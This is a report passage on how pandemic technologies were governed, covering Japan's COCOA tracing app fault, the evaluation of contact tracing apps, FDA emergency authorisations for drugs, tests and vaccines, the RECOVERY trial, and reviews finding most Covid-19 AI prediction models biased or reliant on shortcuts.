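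The ministry had published the source code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and on 25 November someone outside the project reported there that the Android app was not giving warnings. A subcontractor copied the post to a list of issues on 4 December. The main contractor thought the subcontractor was judging how serious each issue was, while the subcontractor thought it only had to copy them. An engineer at another company read the post but dismissed it, not knowing that Android handled the setting differently. Officials had published the code for transparency and had not expected to answer comments on it.

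The developers finally tested the app in January 2021, after reports in the press and on social media. They told the ministry about the fault on 25 January, the ministry announced it on 3 February, and a corrected version followed on 18 February. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について（概要）* (2021), a summary of the inquiry's findings, concluded that missing the fault for four months was a bigger problem than the fault itself. It recommended that government projects build a full test system at the start of development and check regularly that an app still works.

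The order of work shows that privacy seemed more urgent than testing. The government published its privacy assessment of COCOA on 26 May 2020, the day before the ministry hired a company to build the app. The system for testing whether warnings arrived was not ready until nearly four months after the app's release.

### Did anyone ask whether the apps worked?

Other apps had similar faults. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* reports that the NHS app's wrong setting affected Android users more often than others. In Germany, first Android phones and then iPhones failed to run the app's updates in the background, according to DW's *Germany's virus app criticized over warning failures*.

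These cases suggest that the checks covered privacy and security but hardly ever whether the app worked. McGregor (2022) reaches a related conclusion about law in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies*. Governments that recognised the apps' risks tended to concentrate on privacy and data protection, which McGregor considers important but not enough to protect human rights. McGregor proposes a basic requirement to examine digital technologies before governments release them and to monitor them afterwards.

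However, the NHS app had a team called Fix It that worked on its distance measurements. Thompson reports that the improved software scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so given one risky contact and one safe one, it would rank the risky one higher about 85 per cent of the time. A trial in Newham, a diverse London borough, examined why people did not download the app. But the developers did this work themselves, and accurate distance measurements did not prevent the warning threshold from being wrong.

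Australia and Canada went further and officially evaluated their apps, though only after release. The consultancy Abt Associates reviewed Australia's app in March 2021, and the government released the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), under freedom of information law. The Australian Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021) found that in the app's first year or so, 779 users who tested positive agreed to upload their data. The department attributed the app's limited use to Australia's low number of infections and its well-established manual tracing.

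The Canadian government evaluated its exposure notification app to meet a commitment it had made in response to the Privacy Commissioner's review, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App*. One of the evaluation's recommendations was to take more steps to demonstrate effectiveness earlier.

In both Canada and Norway, a body responsible for privacy helped raise the question of whether the apps brought any benefit. European data protection law requires a government to show that an intrusion is proportionate to what it achieves, so a regulator has reason to ask for evidence. The less data an app collects, the weaker that reason becomes. Norway's regulator stopped an intrusive app with no demonstrated benefit, but it had little ground to act against a privacy-preserving app that also had none. Neither data protection law nor Apple and Google's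 conditions required anyone to prove that an app would deliver a warning.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, had asked for broader checks before any NHS app existed. *Exit through the App Store?*, which it published in April 2020, found no evidence to justify releasing a contact tracing app nationally straight away. It proposed a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies, in which experts from several fields would act as gatekeepers by reviewing the evidence, advising on design and overseeing the release. It also asked for a separate independent body to scrutinise policy as the government made it, and for an act of Parliament limiting what the data could be used for, who could see it and how long anyone could keep it.

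The UK government began its Isle of Wight trial about two weeks later. The ethics board gave some of the advice the Institute had in mind, but nobody outside the programme had the power to withhold a release. In *Good Governance and Rule of Law Principles for Data-Driven Technologies*, a study of British pandemic technologies, Edwards and Irving concluded that such apps received little or no public or legislative scrutiny during development.

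Other governments did pass laws. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* found that most countries in the European Economic Area, including Denmark, France and Italy, based their apps at least partly on legislation, while Germany and Ireland relied on users' consent. Legislation did not guarantee scrutiny. Norway's government made a regulation for its first app without public consultation or direct examination by Parliament, although the app launched three weeks after the regulation took effect. For its second app, Norway repealed the regulation and relied on consent. The study criticises this because consent leaves no occasion for a public debate on whether to have an app at all.

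The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023) reviewed contact tracing apps and digital vaccine passports in 34 countries. Most governments had relied on existing laws, and only a few had made strong rules specifically for these technologies. The Institute includes the UK among those few, which is hard to reconcile with Edwards and Irving's account. However, its judgement covers vaccine passports as well as tracing apps and does not concern how the apps were developed.

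The Institute's main criticism was that governments had released the apps without deciding what effectiveness would mean. Some evidence of benefit emerged later, notably for the NHS app, but the Institute found too little to judge the apps' effect internationally. In two years, Australia's COVIDSafe app identified only 17 contacts that manual tracers had not found. The Institute recommended that governments define success and set up an evaluation before releasing such technology again, and that they evaluate the pandemic apps retrospectively.

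By then several countries, including Australia, Canada, Finland and France, had closed their apps and deleted the data. This kept a promise to users but limited what anyone could learn afterwards. England and Wales also deleted the personal data from the NHS app, but may keep the app's anonymous statistics for up to 20 years.

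## How were medicines, tests and vaccines authorised on incomplete evidence?

No law required governments to prove that a contact tracing app worked before releasing it, whereas medicines law required proof and set out how regulators could accept less of it in an emergency. In the United States, they can do so through an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA). Congress created EUAs in 2004 to prepare for biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and the FDA had issued just over 20 before Covid-19. By October 2021 it had issued more than 500 for the pandemic, according to the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the record of a workshop where regulators and their critics reviewed the system. The pandemic EUAs covered tests, masks, ventilators, medicines, vaccines and a few AI tools.

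### How an Emergency Use Authorization works

The process starts with a politician, the US health secretary, who must declare that circumstances justify emergency use, based on a formal finding of an actual or potential emergency or of a serious threat. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists four such declarations for Covid-19, which took effect between 4 February and 27 March 2020. There was one each for diagnostic tests, protective masks and other medical devices, and one for drugs and biological products, including vaccines.

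After a declaration, the FDA can authorise a product that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains:

1. The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" against the disease.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
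4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The second condition, that a product "may be effective", departs furthest from the "substantial evidence" the FDA normally requires, and the FDA itself describes it as a lower standard (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). Reviewers can count laboratory experiments, animal studies and reports of individual patients as well as trials, and they decide case by case how much is enough. A vaccine that has succeeded in a trial of 40,000 people and a drug that has stopped a virus in a dish could therefore both qualify. The fourth condition is also looser than it sounds, because the FDA can treat an approved product as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need.

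Developers can send the FDA data for comment before they apply, which in some cases allows it to decide within hours or days. The authorisation letter sets conditions. As far as the emergency permits, doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation, which benefits and risks remain unknown, what the alternatives are, and that patients may refuse it. The law does not require the formal informed consent that a trial participant would give. The FDA must also set conditions on record-keeping and reporting harms for a wholly unapproved product, but can choose whether to do so for a new use of an approved drug. It can also restrict who gives the product, who receives it and how the company advertises it.

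The FDA can revise or revoke an EUA when new data undermine the four conditions or when public safety requires it. Otherwise, an EUA lasts as long as the declaration behind it. If it lasts more than a year, the FDA must explain to the company in writing what is preventing full approval. The guidance encourages but does not require companies to run controlled trials during the emergency.

### The British, European and WHO routes

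Other authorities had their own ways of releasing products early, and these differed in what the decision legally meant.

| Route | Who decides | What it permits | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Use Authorization (US) | FDA | Use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |
| Temporary authorisation (UK) | The medicines regulator, MHRA, on behalf of ministers | Supply of an unlicensed medicine | Temporary, with conditions |
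| Conditional marketing authorisation (EU) | European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Sale as a licensed medicine while the company completes the evidence | One year, renewable |
| Emergency Use Listing | World Health Organization (WHO) | Nothing by itself, but countries and UN agencies rely on it | Limited, subject to review |

The EU version comes closest to a normal approval. The benefits must already outweigh the risks, and the company must supply the missing data after it receives the licence. The EMA had used this route since 2006. To save time, the EMA added rolling review, which keeps all the checks but has its experts assess each set of results as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application.

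WHO's listing helps countries that cannot repeat a full assessment themselves. At the National Academies workshop, WHO's Mariângela Simão said that 101 low- and middle-income countries had relied on the listing to let vaccines in within 15 days.

The authorisation route made little difference to the speed of the first vaccine decisions. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, the United States on 11 December and the EU on 21 December. Switzerland, which had no emergency route for vaccines, approved it on 19 December. Jörg Schläpfer of Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, told the workshop that emergency authorisation had never been an option there because many Swiss people were reluctant to be vaccinated, so the agency had sped up its ordinary process.

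### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine on 28 March 2020, one day after the declaration for drugs took effect. President Trump had already praised both drugs publicly, and doctors had prescribed them for decades, mainly against malaria. The evidence that they worked against Covid-19 came from laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients.

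The EUA was narrower than the publicity suggested. It covered only hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile, for certain hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. Doctors could also prescribe the drug from ordinary stocks, as they can with any approved drug, so granting or revoking the EUA did not control most of the drug's use. Outside hospitals, the EUA's main effect was probably to suggest that the FDA thought the drug worked.

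Patrizia Cavazzoni, who led the FDA's drug centre, defended the decision at the workshop, saying that patients were dying, there was no standard treatment and no other therapy was in sight. These are good reasons to act quickly but weaker reasons to choose this drug. Although a lack of other treatments makes an effective drug more valuable, it does not make any particular drug more likely to work. Also, when most patients survive a disease, even a useless drug will seem to work for most of those who take it.

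The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, eleven weeks after issuing it. Cavazzoni presented this as the system working as intended, since the agency changed its decision when the data changed. But the most important new data came from a British trial, RECOVERY, rather than from anything in the EUA. On 5 June the trial's investigators had announced that 25.7 per cent of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of 3,132 patients who received usual care. The small difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit. The FDA also cited reports of serious heart problems.

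### How RECOVERY got answers in months

Researchers at the University of Oxford designed RECOVERY so that overloaded hospitals could take part. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and eventually recruited at more than 170 hospitals across the UK's National Health Service. When a patient agreed to take part, a doctor entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments. Staff filled in one short form at the end of the patient's stay or after 28 days, and the researchers took much of the remaining information from national health records. The main question was whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

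Choosing treatments at random made the results trustworthy. If doctors decide who gets a drug, they may give it to patients who are younger, sicker or in better-equipped hospitals, and any difference in deaths may come from that. Randomisation makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in every respect, including those nobody has thought to measure. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, which can bias judgements about symptoms but is much less likely to bias a count of deaths.

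The trial also had to be large. About a quarter of the patients on usual care died, and a useful drug might lower that by three percentage points. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more about a third of the time, so a trial that small could not reliably detect a real gain of three. On 16 June RECOVERY announced its result for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, from about 6,400 patients. The death rate fell from 25.7 per cent with usual care to 22.9 per cent with the drug. It fell from 41.4 to 29.3 per cent among patients on ventilators, and from 26.2 to 23.3 per cent among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and slightly more of them died with the steroid than without it.

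Within 100 days, the RECOVERY trial had identified a treatment that saved lives and shown that a widely promoted one did not. It could do both because the treatments shared one comparison group and one set of procedures, and researchers could add or drop a treatment without starting a new trial. Cavazzoni cited RECOVERY as an example of this approach, known as a master protocol. She said that despite a worldwide surge of trials, few had produced enough data to act on. WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, also thought the many small trials were unproductive. Emer Cooke, who headed the EMA, said that emergency and conditional authorisation had worked better for vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better.

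A country cannot copy RECOVERY simply by writing the same protocol. Britain had a single health service, records that followed patients after they left hospital, and senior doctors who urged hospitals to enrol patients. It also had a very large epidemic, but patient numbers alone were not enough. The US had far more patients and treated a great many of them with plasma, yet learned little from doing so.

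### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. Doctors hoped that its antibodies would help patients who were still ill. From April 2020 the US government supported a programme led by the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, which supplied plasma to hospital patients outside trials. By August, more than 70,000 people had received it.

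The programme had no group of similar patients without plasma, so the researchers compared patients whose plasma happened to contain many antibodies with those whose plasma contained few. In the first week, 8.9 per cent of the high-antibody group died, against 13.7 per cent of the low-antibody group. The comparison was reasonable, because if plasma works, more antibodies ought to work better. But it was not randomised, so the groups might have differed in other ways. It also could not show whether either group did better than patients who had no plasma, because low-antibody plasma might have been harmful.

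The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August, on the eve of the Republican convention and a day after President Trump accused people at the agency of holding up trials. At the press conference, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 people sick with Covid-19. But the 35 per cent was a relative reduction, from a death rate of 13.7 per cent to one of 8.9 per cent. That is about five fewer deaths per 100 patients, and only in comparison with patients given weaker plasma. Hahn accepted the next day that his critics were right.

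The misstatement was a separate failure from the authorisation. Plasma seemed fairly safe, it was plausible that it helped, and the "may be effective" standard requires little more. The greater harm was to research. Patients who could get plasma outside a trial had little reason to join one that gave them only an even chance of receiving it, and American randomised trials struggled to recruit. The RECOVERY trial randomised 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care and found in early 2021 that 24 per cent of each group died within 28 days. If the American programme had randomised one patient in six, it would have had about that many patients in a trial by August 2020.

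Because it was not yet known whether plasma worked, withholding it from half of the patients at random would not necessarily have been cruel, though supporters could argue that the programme gave tens of thousands of dying people a treatment that might have helped. Limited supplies would also have justified a lottery, since hospitals without enough plasma for everyone had to choose between patients anyway. The FDA later restricted the EUA to plasma with high levels of antibodies, then to patients with weak immune systems, and now lists it as revoked.

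### Tests: too few, then too many

American tests for the virus went wrong in two opposite ways within two months. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), by the Office of Inspector General, which audits the agencies of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes both.

The first test came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA authorised it on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC sent it to 115 laboratories, and 26 public health laboratories had reported by 12 February that one of its components did not work. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing until it learned from the media that fewer were, and on 21 February the CDC confirmed that the number was seven. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound and that contamination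 during manufacture had spoiled the test. A longer review of the design would probably not have prevented the failure. A second test would have limited the damage, but no other developer had an EUA until 29 February, and many laboratories did not know that they could apply.

Developers also had too few samples to check their tests against. Of the 226 who told the inspector general they had tried to get material, 173 found it difficult. The FDA therefore accepted contrived samples, which laboratories make by adding viral material to ordinary human specimens. These are easier to obtain than samples from patients but less reliable, because the mixture may not resemble a sample from an infected person. The agency authorised 59 tests on this basis and later sent developers a standard panel of material so that users could compare tests.

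On 29 February the FDA went further and let qualified laboratories use their own tests before review if they validated them, notified the agency and applied for an EUA within 15 working days. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had notified the agency. On 16 March it offered similar terms to commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests, but few accepted. One firm that did found that insurers would not pay for its test until it had an EUA. An EUA also gave companies protection from lawsuits. These incentives led companies to seek review even when they could postpone it.

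The rules for antibody tests were much looser. An antibody test detects a past infection, so it is no use for diagnosing someone who is ill, and the FDA wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. Under the policy of 16 March, developers of antibody tests never had to apply for an EUA. They only had to validate their own tests, notify the FDA and give users certain information, such as that the FDA had not reviewed the test. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale under this policy. Some did not work properly, and others falsely claimed to diagnose Covid-19 or to have FDA approval, according to MedTech Dive.

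Small errors in an antibody test matter most when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have been infected. A test that detects 90 per cent of past infections finds 45 of them. If it also gives a false positive to 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48 people, more than half of those who test positive have never had the virus. Some officials were promoting these tests as a way to reopen the economy, and people who wrongly believed they were immune might have taken more risks.

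On 4 May the FDA required commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA within ten working days. It had also begun evaluating the tests with the National Cancer Institute and other agencies. By July 2021 it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list because their makers had either not applied or not fixed serious problems in time. It expected the makers to withdraw these tests from the market. One test had been on the list for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorise it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported these figures in *COVID-19* (2022). Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the original policy "flawed" in a medical journal.

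The tighter rule did not end the use of unreviewed tests. At the end of September 2021 the FDA had authorised 412 tests and was allowing 370 others that it had not yet assessed. It had checked their applications for obvious problems, but its officials told GAO that this gave no assurance that a test was accurate. It did not know how many of the 370 were being sold or used. By the end of 2021 it had received more than 18,000 reports of performance problems with Covid-19 tests of all kinds. The failure rate cannot be calculated from these reports, partly because the FDA did not track how many tests were in use.

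South Korea had a similar standard for validating tests but a more orderly process. Shuren told the National Academies workshop that the South Korean government took applications for only one month, had earlier access to patients' samples and checked the tests' performance centrally. Before the pandemic, it had also promised to buy tests, which reduced the risk for manufacturers. Shuren concluded that no test should enter the market "sight unseen".

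The FDA has since set out when it would allow unreviewed tests again, as GAO had recommended. Under its *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025), the agency will weigh how urgently people need tests, the harm that false results could do, whether authorised tests can meet demand, and safeguards such as the manufacturer's experience. It intends to stop allowing unreviewed tests once there are enough authorised ones. The guidance is not binding and sets no numbers or deadlines, so its value will depend on officials' willingness to end a popular exemption. RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs* reports that the agency has also finalised advice on how developers should validate tests for new diseases during an emergency, which addresses one of the gaps the inspector general had identified.

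### Vaccines and rules announced in advance

For vaccines, the FDA used the same legal standard but announced what it would accept before any results existed. In June 2020 it said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, and that the lower end of the confidence interval around the estimate should be above 30 per cent. In October it added that at least half the participants should have been followed for two months or more after their last dose.

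The efficacy of a vaccine is the share of cases it prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease with the vaccine ÷ rate of disease with the placebo)

In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, about 43,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, in almost equal numbers. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19 at least a week after the second dose, so efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. This was far above the floor, which was meant to prevent the authorisation of a weak vaccine when there would have been strong pressure to accept anything. A weak vaccine might have led people to drop other precautions or made it harder to test a better one.

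The FDA required two months of follow-up because harmful reactions to vaccines mostly appear within several weeks of a dose. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for an EUA on 20 November, after reaching the two-month mark, so the rule seems to have delayed the application by less than two weeks. Thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every week, so even a short delay did harm, though only a small part of the population could have been vaccinated at first.

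The rule also prevented authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November. The White House held up the October guidance, and the FDA published the two-month requirement in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. President Trump called the requirement a "political hit job". Because the FDA's requirements were public, dropping them would have been an obvious concession. The agency had announced no comparable minimum for hydroxychloroquine or plasma.

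Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, said that his staff had required "clear and compelling efficacy" in large trials, as well as public meetings of advisers and closer monitoring after release. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after monitoring detected a rare and dangerous type of blood clot in six women, among more than 6.8 million doses given. Trials tend to miss harms this rare. The FDA let vaccination resume ten days later with a warning, restricted the vaccine in 2022 and revoked its EUA in 2023.

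Marks admitted that vaccine data on children and pregnant women lagged, and that developers should have sped up those studies as soon as they knew in November 2020 that the vaccines worked. Authorisation also made it harder to continue the original trials, because people in the placebo groups could now get a real vaccine and some left. The bioethicist Ruth Faden called this a conundrum at the workshop, because researchers had a duty to offer participants a vaccine that worked, but a longer comparison would reveal more about how long protection lasted. Dave Chokshi, New York City's health commissioner, told the same meeting that the vaccine EUAs had saved hundreds of thousands of lives that would have been lost waiting for full approval.

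### Staff, political pressure and trust

The FDA did not have enough reviewers for the products it had invited. It accepted every application for a test EUA, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that many were of poor quality and came from developers with little experience of FDA procedures. According to GAO, the FDA received nearly 3,400 requests for tests between February 2020 and December 2021. The average time to reach a decision rose from 3 days to 65, even though the number of staff working on the requests had grown from 60 to 180 in the first year. In March 2020 the division that reviews tests for infections had only two people left to work on anything else, so other products waited longer. The drug centre received 43 per cent more applications to start human trials, with no additional staff.

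In 2021 the FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to assess how it had handled tests. Medtech Insight's *COVID-19* reports that the consultants blamed staff shortages, weak computer systems and the lack of a framework for judging tests in an emergency. The lack of a framework made the other two problems worse, because without a clear idea of which tests the country needed, reviewers had little basis for refusing to look at one. The FDA did not begin to prioritise tests that would expand capacity or access until October 2020. By September 2021 it had declined to review 558 requests.

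Political decisions also changed which tests the FDA reviewed. In August 2020 HHS announced that the FDA would no longer require review of tests that laboratories developed for their own use. The FDA then stopped reviewing them even for laboratories that wanted an EUA, which left those laboratories unsure about insurance and legal protection. HHS reversed the policy in November 2021.

The influence of political pressure on individual EUAs is harder to judge. GAO did not examine whether the FDA's decisions on tests were right. At the National Academies workshop, Marks said that openness and outside advisers protected the agency from interference, and that science had eventually corrected its errors. He was judging his own organisation, and the correction depended partly on RECOVERY, which the FDA had not set up. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who runs a consumer advocacy group, thought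 the flexible standard invited pressure. As far as outsiders could tell, he said, "the flexibility only went one way", towards releasing products.

Lurie conceded that he did not know what the FDA had refused. The agency says little about applications it declines because the law protects companies' confidential information. It therefore cannot easily show the public that it withstood pressure. Cavazzoni asked for wider powers to disclose such information. The secrecy also made the FDA's decisions less useful abroad. Murray Lumpkin of the Gates Foundation said that WHO and poorer countries had come to prefer the EMA and other agencies that shared their full reasoning.

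Workshop participants offered more opinion than measurement on public trust. Faden noted that health officials were calling the vaccines safe and effective while the regulator was saying that it did not yet have enough information for full approval. Both statements were accurate, but they were hard to explain together. Monica Gandhi, a doctor in San Francisco, said that some of her patients thought the vaccine process was experimental and rushed, but a representative of state health officials reported that most of those officials trusted the EUA process. Nobody presented evidence that separated the effects of political pressure, misinformation and the standard itself on trust.

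### How long "temporary" lasted

On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that the circumstances justifying the emergency authorisations for devices no longer existed. The remaining Covid-19 authorisations for tests, masks and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, nearly seven years after the first declaration, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. Those for drugs and biological products can continue until 29 June 2027, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). Kennedy said that ending the declarations would reassure the public that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations* reports.

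The separate public health emergency for Covid-19 ended on 11 May 2023, but this had no effect on the EUAs, which depend on their own declarations. Those declarations had no fixed end date, and health secretaries had little reason to end them, because doing so would take products off the market while leaving them in place had little downside for the government. An EU conditional authorisation, by contrast, lapses unless the Commission renews it each year.

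Some products left the emergency system earlier. The FDA revoked the Covid-19 vaccine EUAs, and several tests gained ordinary clearance. A device whose maker has applied for ordinary clearance can stay on sale after 26 December if the FDA has accepted the application by then but not yet decided on it.

Some older EUAs have lasted even longer. The FDA authorised a test for H7N9 bird flu in April 2013 because of a potential emergency and still lists it as current more than 13 years later, along with tests for Ebola from 2014. Keeping a rarely used test ready may be reasonable, since the outbreak could return and the maker would earn little from full approval. But the FDA states in its guidance that EUAs are not a long-term alternative to approval, and that those issued in preparation for an emergency are not expected to remain in effect indefinitely.

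## What happened to AI tools rushed into use during the pandemic?

The FDA reviewed only a few AI tools under its emergency powers. Researchers published hundreds of others in the first year of the pandemic, to detect Covid-19 or to predict which patients would become seriously ill. Nobody needs a regulator's permission to publish a model, and some developers put theirs online as calculators while journals were still reviewing the papers. Hospitals also used their existing prediction software on Covid-19 patients, although it had been built before the disease was known.

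### Two reviews of the published models

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed these models and was updated until 2022. The reviewers used a standard checklist to judge whether a study's patients, inputs, outcomes or analysis could make a model look better than it is. A model rated at "high risk of bias" may still be useful, but it will probably do worse in practice than its developers reported.

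By 7 April 2020 Wynants and colleagues had found 66 models. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and advised doctors not to use any of them. The final update covers 731 new models and tests of existing ones, from papers up to February 2021. Laboratory tests for the virus were widely available by then, so the reviewers set aside the 125 entries on diagnosis and assessed the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how badly. They rated 545 of these (90 per cent) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 381 newly developed models were at low risk.

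The most common fault was too little data. The typical model was built on data from 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome it was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model can fit coincidences that will not recur in other patients, a problem called overfitting. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on new patients or using a statistical substitute, but they reported doing neither for 96 of the 606 entries. One early model for predicting severe disease in Chinese children was built from the records of 105 patients, eight of them severely ill, and it achieved a perfect score when tested on those same patients.

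Other researchers often could not check the models, because the developers of 69 per cent of the new ones did not publish the underlying equation. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports a later attempt to test models for hospital patients on data from low- and middle-income countries. The team started with 144 candidates and kept four. They dropped most because the hospitals had not recorded the necessary measurements, and 11 because the developers had not described the model fully and did not supply the details when asked.

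A few models were sound. One was QCovid, which estimates the risk that a person in the UK will be admitted to hospital or die with Covid-19. When researchers tested it on new data, it underestimated the danger to people at high risk, so they adjusted it. Such models for the general population typically drew on data from more than a million people. But Wynants and colleagues warn that new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment can make even a good model's estimates wrong.

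Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 319 papers they examined in full, they excluded 258, mostly because the papers did not describe their methods well enough to reproduce. They judged none of the models in the remaining 61 papers fit for clinical use. The 2021 journal version reached the same conclusion about the models in 62 papers (Healthcare in Europe, *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*).

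Roberts and colleagues screened papers strictly, excluding even some from leading journals and ignoring details that developers had included in their online code but not in the paper. They may therefore have missed a good model, but a hospital relying on the published paper could not have identified it either.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Early in 2020, few hospitals had many Covid-19 images to share, so developers often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another. A model trained on such data can score highly by learning any consistent difference between the collections, even one that has nothing to do with the lungs. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

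Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers compared adults with Covid-19 to a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, usually without mentioning that the X-rays came from children. A model could do well on these images by telling children from adults. Another early system scored 0.996 out of 1 in a test that used infected patients from China and uninfected ones from the United States.

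DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what models learn when trained to detect Covid-19 from X-rays. They trained their own models using the same approach as recent papers, with 408 Covid-19 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications, and about 112,000 other X-rays from one American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

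The researchers then mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the result. These included the lungs, but also arrows and the small letters marking the left or right side of the body. When they swapped these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the models' estimates changed accordingly. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Copying the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also made the models more likely to report Covid-19, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

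DeGrave and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on Spanish images from the same region, both with and without Covid-19, but the models did just as badly elsewhere. Simpler models did no better. They also found that patient positioning differed in similar ways in both datasets, so a model could rely on positioning and still do fairly well in an outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

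They tested replicas, so their conclusion applies to a common way of building models and does not prove that any particular product failed. But the fault is hard to remove by cleaning up images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that a model can also use the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray as shortcuts. These depend on the machine and its settings, so cropping out letters and arrows would not remove them.

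### Tests that were not independent

Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only tests on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but one of those tests was not independent. Its developers had trained on two public collections and tested on a third, without realising that the third contained the other two. Roberts and colleagues call such merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". People had copied images between public collections and renamed the resulting collections, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

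Some comparisons were also circular. Developers often compared their model's accuracy with that of the standard laboratory test, having used that same test to decide which patients were infected. A model judged this way could never beat the laboratory test, even if it correctly detected infections the test had missed.

Pandemic AI tools tended to score lower in independent tests. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* describes a system for reading CT scans that its developers tested on data from five outside institutions before selling it. The system still outlined the lungs well but was significantly worse at marking diseased areas and grading how likely Covid-19 was. The developers believed this was the first large independent test of its kind before a product's release.

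Urgency explains only some of these faults. Nobody could have collected thousands of well-documented images in March 2020, but developers could have checked the ages of the patients in a public collection in an afternoon. Wynants and colleagues also found that a quarter of the entries they assessed had adequate data and design, and fell short only in the statistical analysis.

Duplication was the bigger waste. Hundreds of teams built similar models, much as many small drug trials ran alongside RECOVERY, and hardly anyone compared the models on the same patients. A shared set of checked images, withheld from developers, would have let one team test dozens of models.

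Neither review shows how many patients these models affected. *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (Leslie, 2020) drew attention early on to Wynants's warning that doctors under pressure might adopt badly documented models. Wynants and colleagues later learned of models in clinical use without any scientific publication, so their review could not cover them. Reviewers may therefore have known least about the tools that most influenced care.

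### Epic's scores and Covid-19 patients

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. It also offers a prediction model, the Deterioration Index, which estimates how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to need intensive care or die. More than 100 US hospitals had the index, and doctors used it widely during the pandemic although nobody had independently evaluated it, according to *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021). In spring 2020, Epic was still checking the index on Covid-19 patients when its press release quoted a doctor who said it was helping to save lives.

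That evaluation covered 392 Covid-19 patients at the University of Michigan, about a quarter of whom deteriorated. The index had an AUROC of 0.79, which is the chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not (0.5 is guessing). At a high threshold, 74 per cent of the patients it flagged did deteriorate, but it missed 61 per cent of those who deteriorated. In another test, on 500 Covid-19 patients, its AUROC was only 0.63.

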